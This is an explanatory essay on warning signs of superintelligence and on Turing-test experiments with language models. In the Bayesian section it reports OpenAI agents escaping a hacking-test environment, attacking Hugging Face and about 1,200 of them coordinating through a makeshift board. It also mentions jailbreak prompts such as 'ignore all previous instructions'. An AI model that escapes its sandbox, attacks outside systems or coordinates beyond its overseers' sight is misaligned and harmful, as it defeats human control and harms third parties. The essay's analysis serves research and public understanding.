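# Warning signs of approaching superintelligence, and the Turing test as one of them

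## What would count as a warning sign of superintelligence?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. In February 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, asked in MIT Technology Review what would alert people that superintelligence was "around the corner". His article, *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*, listed "canaries", named after the birds that miners once took underground to detect gas. Each was an AI achievement that would give early warning of larger ones.

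The LessWrong post *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* pointed out that writers before Etzioni had argued at length over what would count as a warning sign, without reaching a consensus. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, held that AI has no equivalent of a fire alarm. The general word for such a sign is an indicator, which is anything observable that should change an estimate of how near superintelligence is. Test scores, unemployment figures and a company's record of how much of its code AI wrote can all be indicators.

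### Human-level AI and the intelligence explosion

Superintelligence has to be broad as well as strong. A chess program that beats every living player is superhuman only at chess, so it is not a superintelligence. Human-level AI, which matches people across most intellectual work, is a lower bar. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes such machines as having common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. Many writers call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but their definitions differ enough that they can disagree about whether a given system qualifies.

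An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing growth in AI ability, driven by AI improving AI. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define it as starting with human-level AI and leading fairly soon to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, define it by speed, as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Under a definition by speed, an explosion could begin before any system matches humans across the board, since the AI would only have to be good at AI research. Growing skill at AI research would then be a warning sign to watch for.

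### Good's argument

The argument that leads from clever machines to an explosion comes from I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned as follows:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
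2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An intelligence explosion would follow, and it would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two almost by definition. The fourth also requires the process to repeat, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). One system must design a second, the second a third, and each must be better at design than the one that designed it. Ord allows that the gains might fizzle out, and Good's premises do not exclude this. For example, if the first redesign adds ten units of ability and every later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds twenty units, however many generations follow.

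Good thought the explosion would come "unquestionably". Chan and colleagues put a condition in place of that word. Let $A$ be the quality of AI software and $E$ the amount of research effort going into it. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ measures how much progress extra effort buys and $\beta$ how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software amounts to more researchers, so $E$ rises in proportion to $A$. The growth rate of $A$ then varies as $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress speeds up if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, fades if it is smaller, and holds steady if the two are equal.

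Progress in this model therefore accelerates only when the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ exceeds 1. Chan and colleagues use estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who studied past progress in three subfields of AI and got central values of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average figures ($\lambda = 1.40$, $\beta = 1.01$), each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before, and after roughly a year and a half progress is ten times faster than at the start. But the data are thin. The 90% interval extends below 1 for two of the three subfields, and the estimates come from years when computing power was growing fast, which may have inflated $r$.

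The equation also leaves out several things that could slow progress. Computing power or training data could run short, some research tasks could resist automation, and some steps take time. A large training run, for example, can last three months or more. Ord emphasises this last constraint. He shows that ability cannot grow towards infinity at a fixed date, as it does in the simplest models, unless the time for each cycle of the loop shrinks towards zero. If training runs stay long, people outside the loop get a few months per generation to notice what is happening. They may get less if developers can keep improving a model after its main training run.

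Good began with a machine already beyond every human, which is useless as a warning because superintelligence has by then arrived. Bostrom considers the period just before that. He argues that human-level AI need not be a stopping place, and compares progress to a train that is likely to go straight through "Humanville Station", with the superhuman stop only a short distance further on. He gives no timetable, and the chapter does not prove that the distance is short. But if he is right, any sign that appears only when AI reaches human level comes late.

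### Vinge's symptoms

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave an early set of indicators in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He used "the Singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and the old models of the world stop working, and he listed symptoms that people should notice on the way there. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, eventually causing true technological unemployment. Radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. Vinge thought that an idea once took decades to sink into the culture and by 1993 took about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might only be losing his imagination with age. He also thought that other creative people would come to find it as hard as science-fiction writers already did to see any distance ahead.

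He also described what people should see if the Singularity is *not* coming. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would fail to automate the design of ever more complex machines. Naming such evidence is good practice, since a forecast that no observation could count against is not worth much.

Some of the symptoms are more useful than others. Economists can count jobs, but nobody had an agreed way to measure how fast ideas spread, and in the years after 1993 the web made them spread faster without any help from a superhuman machine. Vinge also expected the triggering event to surprise even the researchers who caused it. His symptoms could at best show that the world had entered roughly the right decade. He gave a wide range for the event itself, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

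### Four standards for an indicator

Lead time is the interval between the appearance of an indicator and the event it warns of. How much is enough depends on what people need to do in that time. Chan and colleagues note that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up, so a sign three months ahead might give a company time to pause a training run but would not give a legislature time to build a regulator. Etzioni expected "ample time", after one of his warning signs appeared, to design off-switches and decide what AI must not do. The LessWrong reply found this inconsistent. It agreed that Etzioni's signs would show human-level AI to be close, and argued that they would therefore leave too little time for work that might need many years.

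An indicator should also be rare when superintelligence is far away, or it will often be a false alarm. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in narrow domains such as mathematics or hacking long before it does so generally. If so, a superhuman proof would be weak evidence that general superintelligence is near. Expert predictions have also been false alarms. Good himself thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. According to Bostrom, forecasters since the 1940s have often predicted that machines with human-level general intelligence were about twenty years away.

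A warning sign should also be measurable, so that two observers with the same evidence agree on whether it has appeared. This is hard even for an intelligence explosion itself, and Chan and colleagues concede that a precise, checkable definition of one remains future work. AI companies also hold much of the evidence, since they use their newest systems internally before anyone else sees them. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but the coverage is patchy.

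The last standard is that a warning sign should stay reliable when developers target it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A test score might track general reasoning fairly well while nobody cares about the score. Once a high score brings publicity and investment, developers have reason to train on problems that resemble the test, and the score can rise without any cheating while general reasoning stays the same. A commenter on the LessWrong reply expected this to affect tests with a rigid format and a small range of problems the most, and thought that a free conversation led by an expert interrogator would be harder to prepare for.

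### How far a sign should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new information, shows how much false alarms weaken a warning sign as evidence. To use purely illustrative numbers, suppose there are 1,000 possible worlds consistent with what is known today, and superintelligence arrives within five years in 100 of them. The starting probability, or prior, is then 10%.

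Now a sign appears. Say that it would appear in 80% of the worlds where superintelligence is near and in 40% of the worlds where it is not. That makes 80 worlds of the first sort and 360 of the other, and

$$\frac{80}{80+360} \approx 18\%$$

Keep everything the same, except that the sign would appear in only 5% of the worlds where superintelligence is not near. The 360 worlds shrink to 45, and

$$\frac{80}{80+45} = 64\%$$

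When superintelligence is close, the sign is equally dependable in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often it appears when superintelligence is not close. Goodhart's law matters here because targeting a sign makes these false alarms more common. A test whose false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 40% as developers trained for it would lose most of its value, even though the headline announcing the result would read the same.

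The prior matters too, because someone who starts with a probability of zero stays there whatever happens. Gizmodo's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we...* recounts that Good, a Bayesian statistician, gave even the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from new data if any turned up.

The formula has no term for how impressive a sign is. People tend to be impressed by what is difficult or unprecedented, but a feat can be both and still be about as likely if superintelligence is forty years away as if it is near. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that in 2026 Musk cited AI systems breaking into outside computer networks and solving open mathematical problems. The neuroscientist Anil Seth replied that from any point on an exponential curve, the path ahead looks impossibly steep and the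 path behind looks flat. If Seth is right, people will feel that they are at the critical point whenever progress is exponential, whether superintelligence is near or far, so someone who began at 10% should stay at 10% despite that feeling.

The break-ins are harder to score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that the engineers had simply failed to seal the environment properly. Poor configuration is common, so if he is right, escapes like this would often be false alarms. But Chan and colleagues describe roughly 1,200 of the agents, meant to work in isolation, then coordinating through a makeshift message board. The badly sealed environment gave them the opportunity to coordinate, but it doesn't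 explain their ability to do so. The coordination therefore probably has a lower false-alarm rate than the escape, though nobody has a figure for either.

The absence of a sign is also evidence, and Etzioni relied on this when he argued that worry was premature until the first warning signs appeared. In the illustration, the sign has an 80% chance of having appeared if superintelligence is within five years and a 5% chance if it is not. If the sign has not appeared, the probability of superintelligence within five years drops from 10% to about 2%. That drop would be reassuring, but it depends on the sign usually appearing early.

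If a sign never gave a false alarm but always appeared exactly one month before superintelligence, observers would learn almost nothing from it until that last month. With the 100 arrivals spread evenly over the five years, only one or two of those worlds would show the sign today, and its absence would lower the estimate only from 10% to 9.8%. Etzioni had a similar complaint about the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a machine from a human by conversation alone. He did not count it among his canaries because he thought passing it would mean that human-level AI was already here.

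## Have machines passed the Turing test?

The British mathematician Alan Turing described the test in 1950 and called it the imitation game. He wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with one that an experiment could answer. Researchers have since run many experiments they called Turing tests, and some announced passes in 2014, 2024 and 2025. Those experiments differed in their rules, judges and length, so whether a machine has passed depends on the version of the test.

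### Turing's game and his forecast

Turing first described the game with three people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room, knowing them only as X and Y, and must decide which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before.

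Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, follow the philosopher Jack Copeland in treating that question as the pass mark. Let $c_M$ be the share of games in which interrogators correctly identify the machine, and $c_W$ the share in which they correctly identify the man who is imitating a woman. The machine passes if

$$c_M \le c_W$$

The pass mark depends on how well men imitate women, so an experimenter has to run the game with a man as well as with a machine. Most researchers run only the game with the machine and set the pass mark at 50%, the score an interrogator would get by guessing.

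Turing's paper also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the correct identification after five minutes of questioning. A machine could fulfil this prediction by fooling interrogators in 30% of games. People have often treated 30% as the pass mark, which Copeland considers a misreading. In 1952, Turing said it would take "at least 100 years" for a machine to pass. This supports Copeland, because the two estimates are hard to reconcile unless the 30% was a milestone some way short of a pass.

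### Two players or three

In 1952 Turing also described a version in which a jury questions a single contestant and decides whether it is a human or a machine. This two-party form needs fewer people per game, and many later experiments used it.

The weakness of the two-party test, in which the judge talks to either a human or a machine, is that the result depends on how readily judges call anyone human. A judge who always answers "human" would pass even a very bad machine. In the three-party game, the judge talks to a human and a machine at once, knows that there is one of each, and must choose between them.

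In a 2024 experiment, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, had judges talk for five minutes with either a person or a chatbot. According to Temtsin and colleagues, the judges mistook OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human in 54% of its games, and Jones and Bergen called this a pass because it was above 50%. But the judges recognised real people as human 67% of the time, so GPT-4 seemed less human than a person did. The three-party form of the test is harder for a machine because it has to compete directly with a person, and the interrogator can use any difference between their answers.

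### Attempts before the large language models

Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversations, using simple rules to turn the user's statements into questions. In 1972 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues gave physicians transcripts of conversations with PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient, and the physicians struggled to tell them from transcripts of conversations with people. Both roles were well chosen, because a therapist can answer a question with a question and people don't expect a paranoid patient to be forthcoming.

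From 1991 the businessman Hugh Loebner funded an annual contest, the Loebner Prize. At first the judges could discuss only one topic with each contestant, chosen by the contestant. The most humanlike program won a bronze medal, and a program that convinced half the jury would win a silver medal and $25,000. The $100,000 grand prize was originally for passing a two-party test. Some entrants became much better at the game without showing any capacity for thought, and partly for this reason the organisers later reserved the grand prize for a "Total Turing Test", which also requires a robot body. The contest adopted the three-party form in 2004 and ended after 2019. Rob Wortham, whose society had hosted it, told Biever (2023, *The Easy Intelligence Tests That AI Chatbots Fail*) that Loebner had died and the money had run out.

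The best-known claim of a pass from this period came in 2014, when the University of Reading held a competition to mark the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. Using the 30% from Turing's forecast as the pass mark, the organisers announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed. Its developers had presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and Copeland objected that this might have made the judges more tolerant of its limited conversation. A judge would be less likely to hold a clumsy or ignorant answer against a foreign schoolboy than against an educated adult writing in English.

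### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

More recent contestants are large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, which learn to predict the next word by training on vast amounts of text. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), released in March 2025, reported the first experiments in which such a model passed a three-party test. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published an extended version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), in May 2026.

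The two original studies had 284 participants, 126 of them undergraduates at the university and 158 from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Jones and Bergen randomly assigned them to be interrogators or human witnesses. The interrogator saw a split screen with one conversation on each side, had five minutes for both, and then had to say which witness was human, how confident they were, and why. The participants played 1,023 games, an average of about seven each.

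The machine witnesses were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA. Each language model received written instructions, called a prompt. A basic prompt told the model it was taking part in a Turing test. A longer one also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

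| Machine witness | Persona | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% |
| ELIZA | not applicable | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games, well above chance. They chose LLaMa in 56%, which was statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

A perfect imitator would be judged human 50% of the time, because interrogators could only guess. They judged GPT-4.5 to be human in 73% of games, so they evidently noticed a difference between it and the humans but misread it. Reversing all their verdicts would have correctly identified GPT-4.5 in 73% of games. The machine fitted their idea of a human better than the humans did, which is different from being indistinguishable from a human, although the scoring rule counts both as a pass.

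The experiment included ELIZA as a check on the judges. If they had been inattentive or had clicked at random, they would have picked ELIZA as the human about half the time, and a 50% score for a language model would have meant nothing. They picked it in 23% of games, significantly less than chance. In an earlier two-party study by Jones and Bergen, from October 2023, ELIZA did better than every chatbot built on GPT-3.5. A Yahoo headline cited by Temtsin and colleagues attributed this to judges finding ELIZA "too bad" to be an AI, and something similar may explain some of the 23%.

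### What the interrogators asked

Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that most interrogators made small talk, asking about daily activities, opinions and emotional experiences. They tended to judge a witness human if it made small typing errors, did not know something, or answered directly without sounding formal.

A language model can supply all of these on request. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, and that this was not the kind of problem-solving he thought Turing had in mind. A chatbot that knows everything looks suspicious, so not knowing things helped a witness seem human.

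Jones and Bergen found that the most accurate interrogators said something strange or tried a "jailbreak", a message designed to make a language model abandon its instructions. A person told to ignore all previous instructions will probably be puzzled or make a joke, whereas a model may obey. Few interrogators thought of this. The undergraduates did slightly better than the online participants, perhaps because they could ask each other about life on their shared campus.

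The win rates therefore depend on the interrogators as well as the model. If all the interrogators had known the jailbreaks, GPT-4.5 might have scored far below 73%. It might also have resisted the jailbreaks if someone had written its prompt with such interrogators in mind.

### How much of the pass belongs to the prompt

Without the persona, GPT-4.5's win rate fell from 73% to 36%, and the model failed the test. A human had worked out which character would be convincing, and the model only played it. Bergen accepts this point, and told UC San Diego that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that takes. The character also resembles Eugene Goostman, as Temtsin and colleagues had already said of a similar prompt in the 2024 experiment. Interrogators do not expect long or learned answers from a laconic young person who isn't taking the game seriously.

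But the persona cannot be the whole explanation. LLaMa had the same persona and won 17 percentage points fewer games than GPT-4.5, so the model made a difference too. Some instructions are also unavoidable, because companies train their chatbots to say that they are AI, and a model that did so in its first reply would fail for a reason unrelated to its abilities. Human witnesses in Turing's game know what they are trying to achieve, and a machine needs to be told at least its goal.

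The basic prompt did give the models this much, and they still lost. GPT-4.5 seems to have passed the five-minute test with the help of a short piece of human advice, but not when left to choose its own approach. Goostman needed a team to build a character into the program, while GPT-4.5 needed only a page or so of instructions, and anyone could write another.

### Fifteen minutes

Interrogators had five minutes for two conversations, an average of two and a half minutes per witness, so Jones and Bergen ran a replication with 205 new participants from Prolific and a fifteen-minute limit. Dolan reports win rates of 59% for GPT-5 with a persona, 56% for LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona, and 17% for ELIZA. The language models passed again, but ELIZA's lower score suggests that the extra time helped interrogators somewhat.

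GPT-4.5 scored 73% in the five-minute test and GPT-5 scored 59% in the fifteen-minute test, but these are different models, so the drop can't be attributed to the longer conversation. Only LLaMa and ELIZA were tested at both lengths. LLaMa scored 56% both times, but the five-minute figure includes the undergraduates, who were better judges, and the fifteen-minute figure does not. A comparison restricted to Prolific participants might show that LLaMa's score fell somewhat. The replication does show that tripling the time did not let ordinary interrogators identify these models reliably.

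### A stricter test of GPT-4-Turbo

Two months before Jones and Bergen released their results, Temtsin and colleagues published an experiment with the opposite outcome. They tried to follow Turing's instructions as closely as possible, and they appear to be the only researchers who also ran the man-and-woman game to measure the pass mark. They played 37 games of each kind with 185 people from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Interrogators sat in a separate room with a laptop for each witness and could take as long as they liked. Because Turing said that judges should not be experts on machines, the researchers excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments from the games with the computer.

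The interrogators identified the man in 16 of 37 games (43%). They identified the computer, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, in all but one game (97%). GPT-4-Turbo failed even by the lenient standard in Turing's forecast.

Temtsin and colleagues consider the absence of a time limit important. Games with the computer took about 14 minutes on average, and only four of the experiment's 74 games ended within five minutes, so interrogators who are free to continue usually want more than the five minutes that other experiments allowed. But the data cannot show that the extra time caused the computer's failure. The statistical analysis found no significant effect of duration on accuracy, and interrogators gave only one wrong verdict in the computer games, which left hardly any variation in accuracy to explain. Interrogators also chose when to stop, so some games may have been short because the verdict was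 easy to reach.

The prompt is at least as likely an explanation. It instructed GPT-4-Turbo to pose as a University of Canterbury student and use formal language in answers of up to two sentences, while making frequent grammatical errors. Formality was one reason Jones and Bergen's interrogators suspected a machine. GPT-4-Turbo's interrogators were themselves from the University of Canterbury, so the model was posing as someone whose daily life they knew well. The model was also older than GPT-4.5. Because the two experiments differed in model, prompt, setting and time limit, nobody can say how much each contributed.

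The article ends without estimating how long it will be before conversational programs have any chance of passing. Jones and Bergen's preprint appeared about eight weeks later. The failure involved only one model with one prompt, so it gave very little indication of how a newer model would perform.

### Reading a conversation and leading one

A much larger study tested both passive and active judges. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour, 2026) reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. In most of these tests, unlike in Turing's, the judges looked at a finished answer, such as an image caption, a word association or a record of eye movements, and said whether a human or an AI had produced it. Many of the AI systems were also several generations old. Despite its size, the study therefore provides little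 evidence about whether a current chatbot can survive questioning.

The preprint, Zhang and colleagues' *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, summarises each task with a score for how easily judges could detect the machine:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p(H|H) + p(M|M)\right)$$

Here $p(H|H)$ is the share of human answers that judges correctly called human, and $p(M|M)$ is the share of machine answers they correctly called machine-made. $D$ is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing. For written conversations the two shares were 66% and 47%, so $D$ was about 0.57, only slightly better than guessing.

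The same researchers then built a phone app for a live three-party test. A judge questioned one person and one AI system, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, for up to twenty exchanges. The judges correctly told the two apart every time. A chatbot of the same generation had been hard to spot in the finished transcripts, where it imitated people better than most of the other systems.

Zhang and colleagues offer several reasons for the contrast. Judges in the live test chose the topics, so they could ask about family or age, or about technical points of chemistry that few people would know but the model could easily answer. The model sometimes refused a question on the ground that it was an AI program. The timing of its replies may also have been a clue, since the human witnesses were typing on phones. Some of these clues have nothing to do with conversational ability, so the perfect score probably exaggerates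 the gap between people and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Still, the result is a good reason not to count success with passive readers as passing the Turing test.

A follow-up used Meta's LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards switched off so that it would not refuse questions. The 28 participants produced 188 trials of up to eight exchanges. The judges were no longer perfect, but they got better as the number of exchanges rose. This fits the common view that machines become easier to detect over a long conversation, but it is slightly at odds with LLaMa-3.1-405B's steady 56% in Jones and Bergen's experiments. That model is larger and newer and had a carefully written persona, so both findings may be right.

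### Expert judges and machine judges

Turing wanted judges who were not experts. Many people who doubt the recent passes want expert judges, because an expert knows where language models tend to fail. There is little evidence on whether experts are better judges. Zhang and colleagues gave their language tasks to 33 AI experts, who recognised machine answers more accurately than other people but were no better at recognising human ones. The experts read fixed answers and could not ask questions, so it is unknown how well they would have done as interrogators. Dolan lists a test with computer scientists as judges among possibilities for future research.

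Software can also act as the judge. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on answers labelled as human or machine-made. It correctly flagged 83% of machine-written image captions, while people flagged 46%. In conversations, it flagged 67% of machine-written sentences, compared with 47% for people who read the whole exchange. The text evidently contained clues that people missed. But in the conversation task, the classifier did slightly worse than people when judging AI systems that were missing from its training data.

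Turing's game tests only whether a human interrogator can tell a machine from a person. A machine can therefore pass even if its writing is statistically very different from human writing and easy to detect by other means.

### The bet for 2029

A contributor to an Effective Altruism Forum page, *large language models pass the turing test*, argued in response to Jones and Bergen's preprint that nobody should say AI has passed until it does so under other conditions. The best-known demanding conditions come from a 2002 bet, in which the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor wagered that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 and the inventor Ray Kurzweil took the other side. They put up $10,000 each and published detailed rules on the Long Bets website.

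Under those rules, a committee chooses three judges and three human contestants. Each judge interviews the machine and each of the three people by text for two hours, then ranks all four by how human they seem. To pass, the machine must convince at least two of the judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

Two hours is about 48 times as long as the two and a half minutes each witness got on average in Jones and Bergen's original studies. A judge with that much time can return to a story from the first ten minutes and check whether the details still agree, or teach the contestant an invented game and see how well it plays. The committee can also pick judges who know the jailbreaks, so the approach that was most effective in Jones and Bergen's data would become routine.

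The rules are much less strict about chance. Suppose a machine has a 30% probability of fooling any one judge, as in Turing's forecast, and the judges decide independently. The probability that it fools at least two of three is

$$3(0.3)^2(0.7) + (0.3)^3 \approx 22\%$$

A machine well short of passing would thus have more than a one-in-five chance of meeting the first condition in a single contest. The ranking makes a lucky win less likely, but a verdict from three judges would still be much weaker statistical evidence than one from a thousand games. A convincing test would combine the bet's long interviews with a sample closer in size to Jones and Bergen's. At two hours each, even a hundred interviews would take two hundred hours of judges' time.

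The bet runs until the end of 2029, and neither man appears to have conceded. Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games fall far short of its conditions. Temtsin and colleagues gave their interrogators no time limit, but the games with the computer lasted about 14 minutes on average.

### The versions that machines have passed

Machines have met Turing's forecast for five-minute tests, about 25 years after the date he gave. Even without a persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B had win rates of 36% and 38%, above the 30% he expected. With a persona, both also passed a five-minute, three-party test by the usual 50% mark, against interrogators with no special training. LLaMa and GPT-5 later did the same in fifteen-minute tests.

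Turing's own pass mark is harder to apply, because the only measurement of it comes from 37 man-and-woman games in New Zealand, where interrogators were right 43% of the time. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were right in 27% of their games against GPT-4.5 with a persona and in 44% of those against LLaMa. By that measure, GPT-4.5 passes easily and LLaMa roughly matches the mark. But 37 games leave a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way, and the man-and-woman games lasted 24 minutes on average. Settling the question would require the same group of interrogators to play both games with the same time limit.

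None of these experiments shows a machine passing hours of questioning, or live questioning by experts who know its weaknesses. GPT-4-Turbo's failure in New Zealand is weak evidence of how a newer model with a better prompt would do there. There is no result under the conditions of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet.

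## Does passing the Turing test warn that superintelligence is near?

Etzioni's reason for leaving the Turing test off his list of canaries takes three steps:

1. Only human-level AI can pass the Turing test.
2. Superintelligence will quickly follow human-level AI.
3. So when a machine passes, superintelligence is already close, and the pass gives no useful lead time.

Etzioni asserts the first step and reports the second as a belief held by many computer scientists. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, stated the conclusion more bluntly than he did, saying that it would be too late by the time an AI passed the Turing test.

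The argument fails if a machine can pass the test without being at human level. A pass might then come some years before superintelligence, which would make the test an early warning, contrary to what Etzioni said. Or it might come many decades before and be a false alarm.

### What the five-minute games measured

GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games without a persona and 73% with one. Its ability to do mathematics or plan a project was the same in both conditions, so general ability doesn't explain the 37-point difference. Jones and Bergen found the persona by trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study and keeping what worked best. They think it doesn't really matter whether the model or the prompt's writers get the credit, since a developer could train the persona into the model permanently. That is reasonable when asking whether machines can pass as people, but the distinction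 matters a great deal for a warning sign, because a better prompt could let an AI pass the test without any change in the underlying model.

The comparison with ELIZA also counts against Etzioni's first premise. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA among either the undergraduates or the online participants. The samples were small, and a larger study might well have found a significant difference (among the online participants, GPT-4.5 scored 42% and ELIZA 27%). But GPT-4.5 came after nearly six more decades of research, and a good measure of progress towards human-level AI would easily distinguish the two programs.

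The interrogators' questions help explain this. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The median game had eight messages. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's style of language. The games therefore had low construct validity as a test of intelligence, meaning they measured little of the ability that people often take the Turing test to measure.

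Jones and Bergen call the Turing test a test of humanlikeness. They suggest that in Turing's day intelligence may have looked like the biggest obstacle to seeming human, so a test of humanlikeness was nearly a test of intelligence. Computers have since become very good at chess and arithmetic, and people now look for humanity in humour, warmth and slang. As a result, the test measures intelligence less well than it would have in 1950.

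They argue against the idea that the models won by cheap tricks. Tricks might make a machine plausible, but in a three-party game it must seem more human than a real person does. This argument is only partly convincing. ELIZA relies on tricks and lost about three-quarters of its games, so a winner does need to converse fluently. But once both witnesses are fluent, the interrogator has to decide on some other basis, and the machine may win on style alone.

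So the first premise is false for the five-minute test. Etzioni may have meant a much harder test, and whether the premise is true for that one is an older dispute.

### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that would pass a one-hour test with no intelligence at all. A huge team of programmers first lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. The list is enormous but finite, because there is a limit to what anyone can type in an hour. The machine then works as follows:

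1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence.

The machine continues like this for the hour. Block suggests that the programmers could keep its replies consistent by writing down what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine would answer any question sensibly, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.

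Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever someone says. If the machine has that capacity but no intelligence, then intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers. One objection is that this would make every computer unintelligent, since people program them all. Block replies that a machine with its own mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, whoever built it. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami argues against Block in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

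Nobody could build Block's machine. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point in a conversation, eighty words would allow $10^{80}$ different conversations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. A good typist can produce eighty words in about a minute. The machine is a counterexample to a definition of intelligence, but it gives no reason to expect false alarms in practice.

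In the same article, Block raised a more practical worry, that people are easy to fool. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA privately. Block expected that a more complex program, still without intelligence, might fool almost any judge. He thought it silly to decide whether a machine thinks by a test that depends on how suspicious its judges are.

He also gives the example of a man named Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones appears to be a genius, but he can never play better than the grandmasters because all his moves are theirs. A machine that passed the Turing test by echoing people would be similarly limited by the people it echoed. The test cannot show whether a machine has such a limit, because a witness trying to seem like an ordinary person never needs to do anything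 an ordinary person could not.

### French's questions and Dennett's city

Robert French, a cognitive scientist, thought the test was too hard, and hard in the wrong way. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he proposed questions such as how well "Flugblogs" would do as the name of a breakfast cereal. Most English speakers would dislike the name without being able to say exactly why. Their judgement comes from many half-conscious associations between sounds, words and experiences, which French called subcognitive. An interrogator could ask a sample of people such questions beforehand, then see which witness's ratings were closer to theirs. French believed that only a machine that had experienced the world as people do could answer convincingly.

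Robert French compared the Turing test to a test for flight devised on an island where the only flying creatures are seagulls. The islanders decide that a thing can fly if nobody can tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters and bats fail even though they fly, because the test detects seagulls rather than flight in general.

French was writing before language models, which learn from vast amounts of text written by people. That text probably contains many of the associations he had in mind, so his questions may expose fewer machines than he expected. His criticism of the test does not depend on this, because the questions measure how closely a machine resembles people whether or not it passes.

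The philosopher Daniel Dennett had defended the test five years earlier in *Can Machines Think?* (1985). He argued that anything able to keep up an unrestricted conversation with a capable and suspicious judge could also do countless other intelligent things. He compared the Turing test to a test for great cities, in which a visitor must be able to hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch, all on a randomly chosen day. None of these makes a city great, but in practice only a great city offers all of them.

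Dennett saw that a small town could cheat its way onto the list by hiring some musicians and basketball players, renting a cheap Rembrandt and finding a cook. The test works only while nobody is trying to pass it without being a great city, which is another example of Goodhart's law. A developer who trains a chatbot to seem human, or a researcher who searches for the best persona, is doing the same thing as the small town.

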